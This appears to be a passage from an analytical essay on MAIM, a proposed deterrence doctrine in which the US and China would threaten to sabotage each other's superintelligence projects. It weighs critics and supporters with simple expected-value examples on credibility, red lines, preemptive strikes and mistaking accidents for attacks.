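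Root then adds three complications one at a time, and each makes the rivalry less stable: "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated dealings, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. In the example, wonder weapons would make a rival's progress more harmful and sabotage more worthwhile.

The result on repetition is more surprising, because repeated dealings can sustain restraint when each side can punish cheating in time. One possible reason for the difference is that damage lasts, so a government may sabotage its rival now to face a weaker one in the next round. In Root's last version, shared risks such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems build up over time and could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

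### Would a government carry out the threat?

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Suppose China has held back, the United States is racing, and Chinese leaders are deciding whether to strike. They value doing nothing at 0, a strike that leads to a limited conflict at 1, and a strike that leads to a major war at −20. Striking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a major war is below about 5%. If they expected an American victory to leave them with −5 instead of 0, they would accept a risk of up to about 29%. If they thought an American victory would be as bad as a major war, they would accept almost any risk.

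The threat is therefore most believable when leaders think that losing the race would be ruinous. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to defeat a great power easily. If policymakers agree, preventive war over AGI should be unlikely. MAIM would then be a weak deterrent, though states would also have less reason to race in secret.

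In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives rough odds for each step of the argument. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then act against American projects, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But Delaney counts the second step as having happened only if China's actions cause a delay of that length, so the chance of a six-month delay on these numbers is at least 42%. The 25% figure is the chance that the United States also backs down.

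Delaney's reasons for doubt seem at least as useful as the numbers. Chinese leaders might fear American retaliation, or they might see no need to attack because they expect to catch up quickly. An American lead of six to nine months makes catching up plausible, unless American AI begins to improve itself much faster or China lacks the chips to compete even with copied models. American leaders would find it easier to back down if China slowed its own programme too.

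Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, is more sceptical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also found little sign that either government was yet thinking in these terms, since Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 on an "intelligence explosion" suggests that Chinese thinking may be changing, though it didn't propose stopping anyone's project by force.

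### Deciding when a rival has crossed the line

A threat of sabotage encourages restraint only if a strike is much more likely against a country that races than against one that doesn't. Let f be the chance that a country is struck by mistake while holding back. Joint restraint is then worth 3(1 − f). If racing alone brings a 60% chance of a strike, racing alone is worth 2, so it becomes the better choice again once f is above one third.

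Such mistakes could be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance that China has started an intelligence recursion, and that American analysts would report one 80% of the time if it had and 10% of the time if it hadn't. After such a report, the chance that the recursion is real would be only about 30%.

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. In AI, a country could approach recursive self-improvement through many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A model built to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Developers often can't predict how capable their next model will be, and a foreign intelligence agency knows less than they do. Neither Amodei's warning that AI was speeding up its own development nor Zhipu's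 plan for a self-training model was a point at which a rival should have acted.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never specified the threshold, and no rival has tested it. Similarly, a state could use small early responses to warn a rival that it was getting too close. The comparison is limited because everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas a recursion could begin inside a data centre without any outward sign.

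David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, governments would need to set an earlier red line.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that threats would also give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer red lines based on activity that outsiders can already observe, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. But these would hold back advanced AI altogether, along with its benefits, so governments might be much less willing to accept them.

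### Why a government might strike early

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A government would have the most reason to act early if it expected a rival's project to become harder to stop.

Suppose American officials think there is a 40% chance that a Chinese project is dangerous, and they will know in a year. Losing to a dangerous project would do the United States 20 units of harm, and striking would do 5. A strike now would succeed 80% of the time, so the expected harm is 5 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 20, or 6.6. If a strike would still succeed 60% of the time next year, the expected harm from waiting is only 5.2, because the officials would strike only if the project turned out to be dangerous. If China were moving the project somewhere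 so secure that a later strike would work only 20% of the time, striking later would no longer be worthwhile, and the expected harm from waiting would be 8. The officials would then do better to strike now, even though they think the project is probably harmless.

Protecting an AI project can therefore provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, at least while the protection is incomplete. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments against hardening projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with open military attack, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. But a government that leaves its projects exposed to sabotage also exposes them to theft.

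Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in *Intelligence Rising*, a board game about the AI race, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers say this has become a greater concern over time. Players face no real consequences, so the game probably overstates how readily governments would attack, but it shows that people think of attacking even when no one has proposed it as a doctrine.

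Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody is racing, but it doesn't settle whether announcing the threat makes an attack less likely.

### Accidents that look like attacks

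An announced policy of sabotage would also change how governments interpret ordinary failures. Suppose a major American AI project has a 20% chance each year of a serious accidental failure. If the yearly chance of Chinese sabotage is 1%, an unexplained failure has about a 5% chance of being sabotage. If China adopts MAIM and the yearly chance of sabotage rises to 20%, an unexplained failure is as likely to be sabotage as an accident.

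Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter. That may be true, but not knowing who attacked makes accidents more dangerous, because a government may blame the wrong country for an attack, or blame a country for an accident.

RAND researchers ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). The advisers recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The new US–China incident channel might help, though a saboteur could use it to deny involvement.

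### Do the threats calm distrust or feed it?

MAIM could ease distrust by giving each government a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on the other's goodwill. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as promising despite its risks. They say it would slow both sides down, though they don't expect it to halt AI progress permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to cooperation, since wary governments are unlikely to accept limits that nobody can enforce.

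Preparing to sabotage a rival requires spying on its laboratories and planning attacks in peacetime, which is also what an aggressor would do. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands do both anyway. The rival's officials may still react more strongly to an announced policy than to spying they had assumed was happening.

A threat of sabotage can reduce trust while also reducing the amount of trust that restraint requires. Suppose Chinese officials are 70% confident that the United States is a security seeker and would hold back if China did. They then discover American preparations for sabotage, which they would expect from half of security seekers and 90% of committed racers. Their confidence falls to 56%. If they see a 60% chance that the United States would sabotage a lone racer, they need only 50% confidence to hold back, so they do. If they see a 50%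 chance, they need 67% confidence, so they race, and the threat has reduced their trust without deterring them.

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improved its intelligence, kept investing to avoid falling far behind, and made its society and AI infrastructure more resilient. He argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, which was stable because neither side could win by striking first. His plan, like Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, would make falling behind less frightening.

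Mazarr's proposal depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If he is wrong, a promise not to interfere would be hard to keep when it mattered most. Some of his measures could also alarm a rival. Continued investment might look like racing, and hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure to protect them would make it much harder for either side to verify a limit on chips.

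Delaney thinks verification is crucial to whether a MAIM arrangement could last for years, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first. With good verification, sabotage could become a last resort against a country caught breaking an agreed limit, providing some of the enforcement that no international court can.
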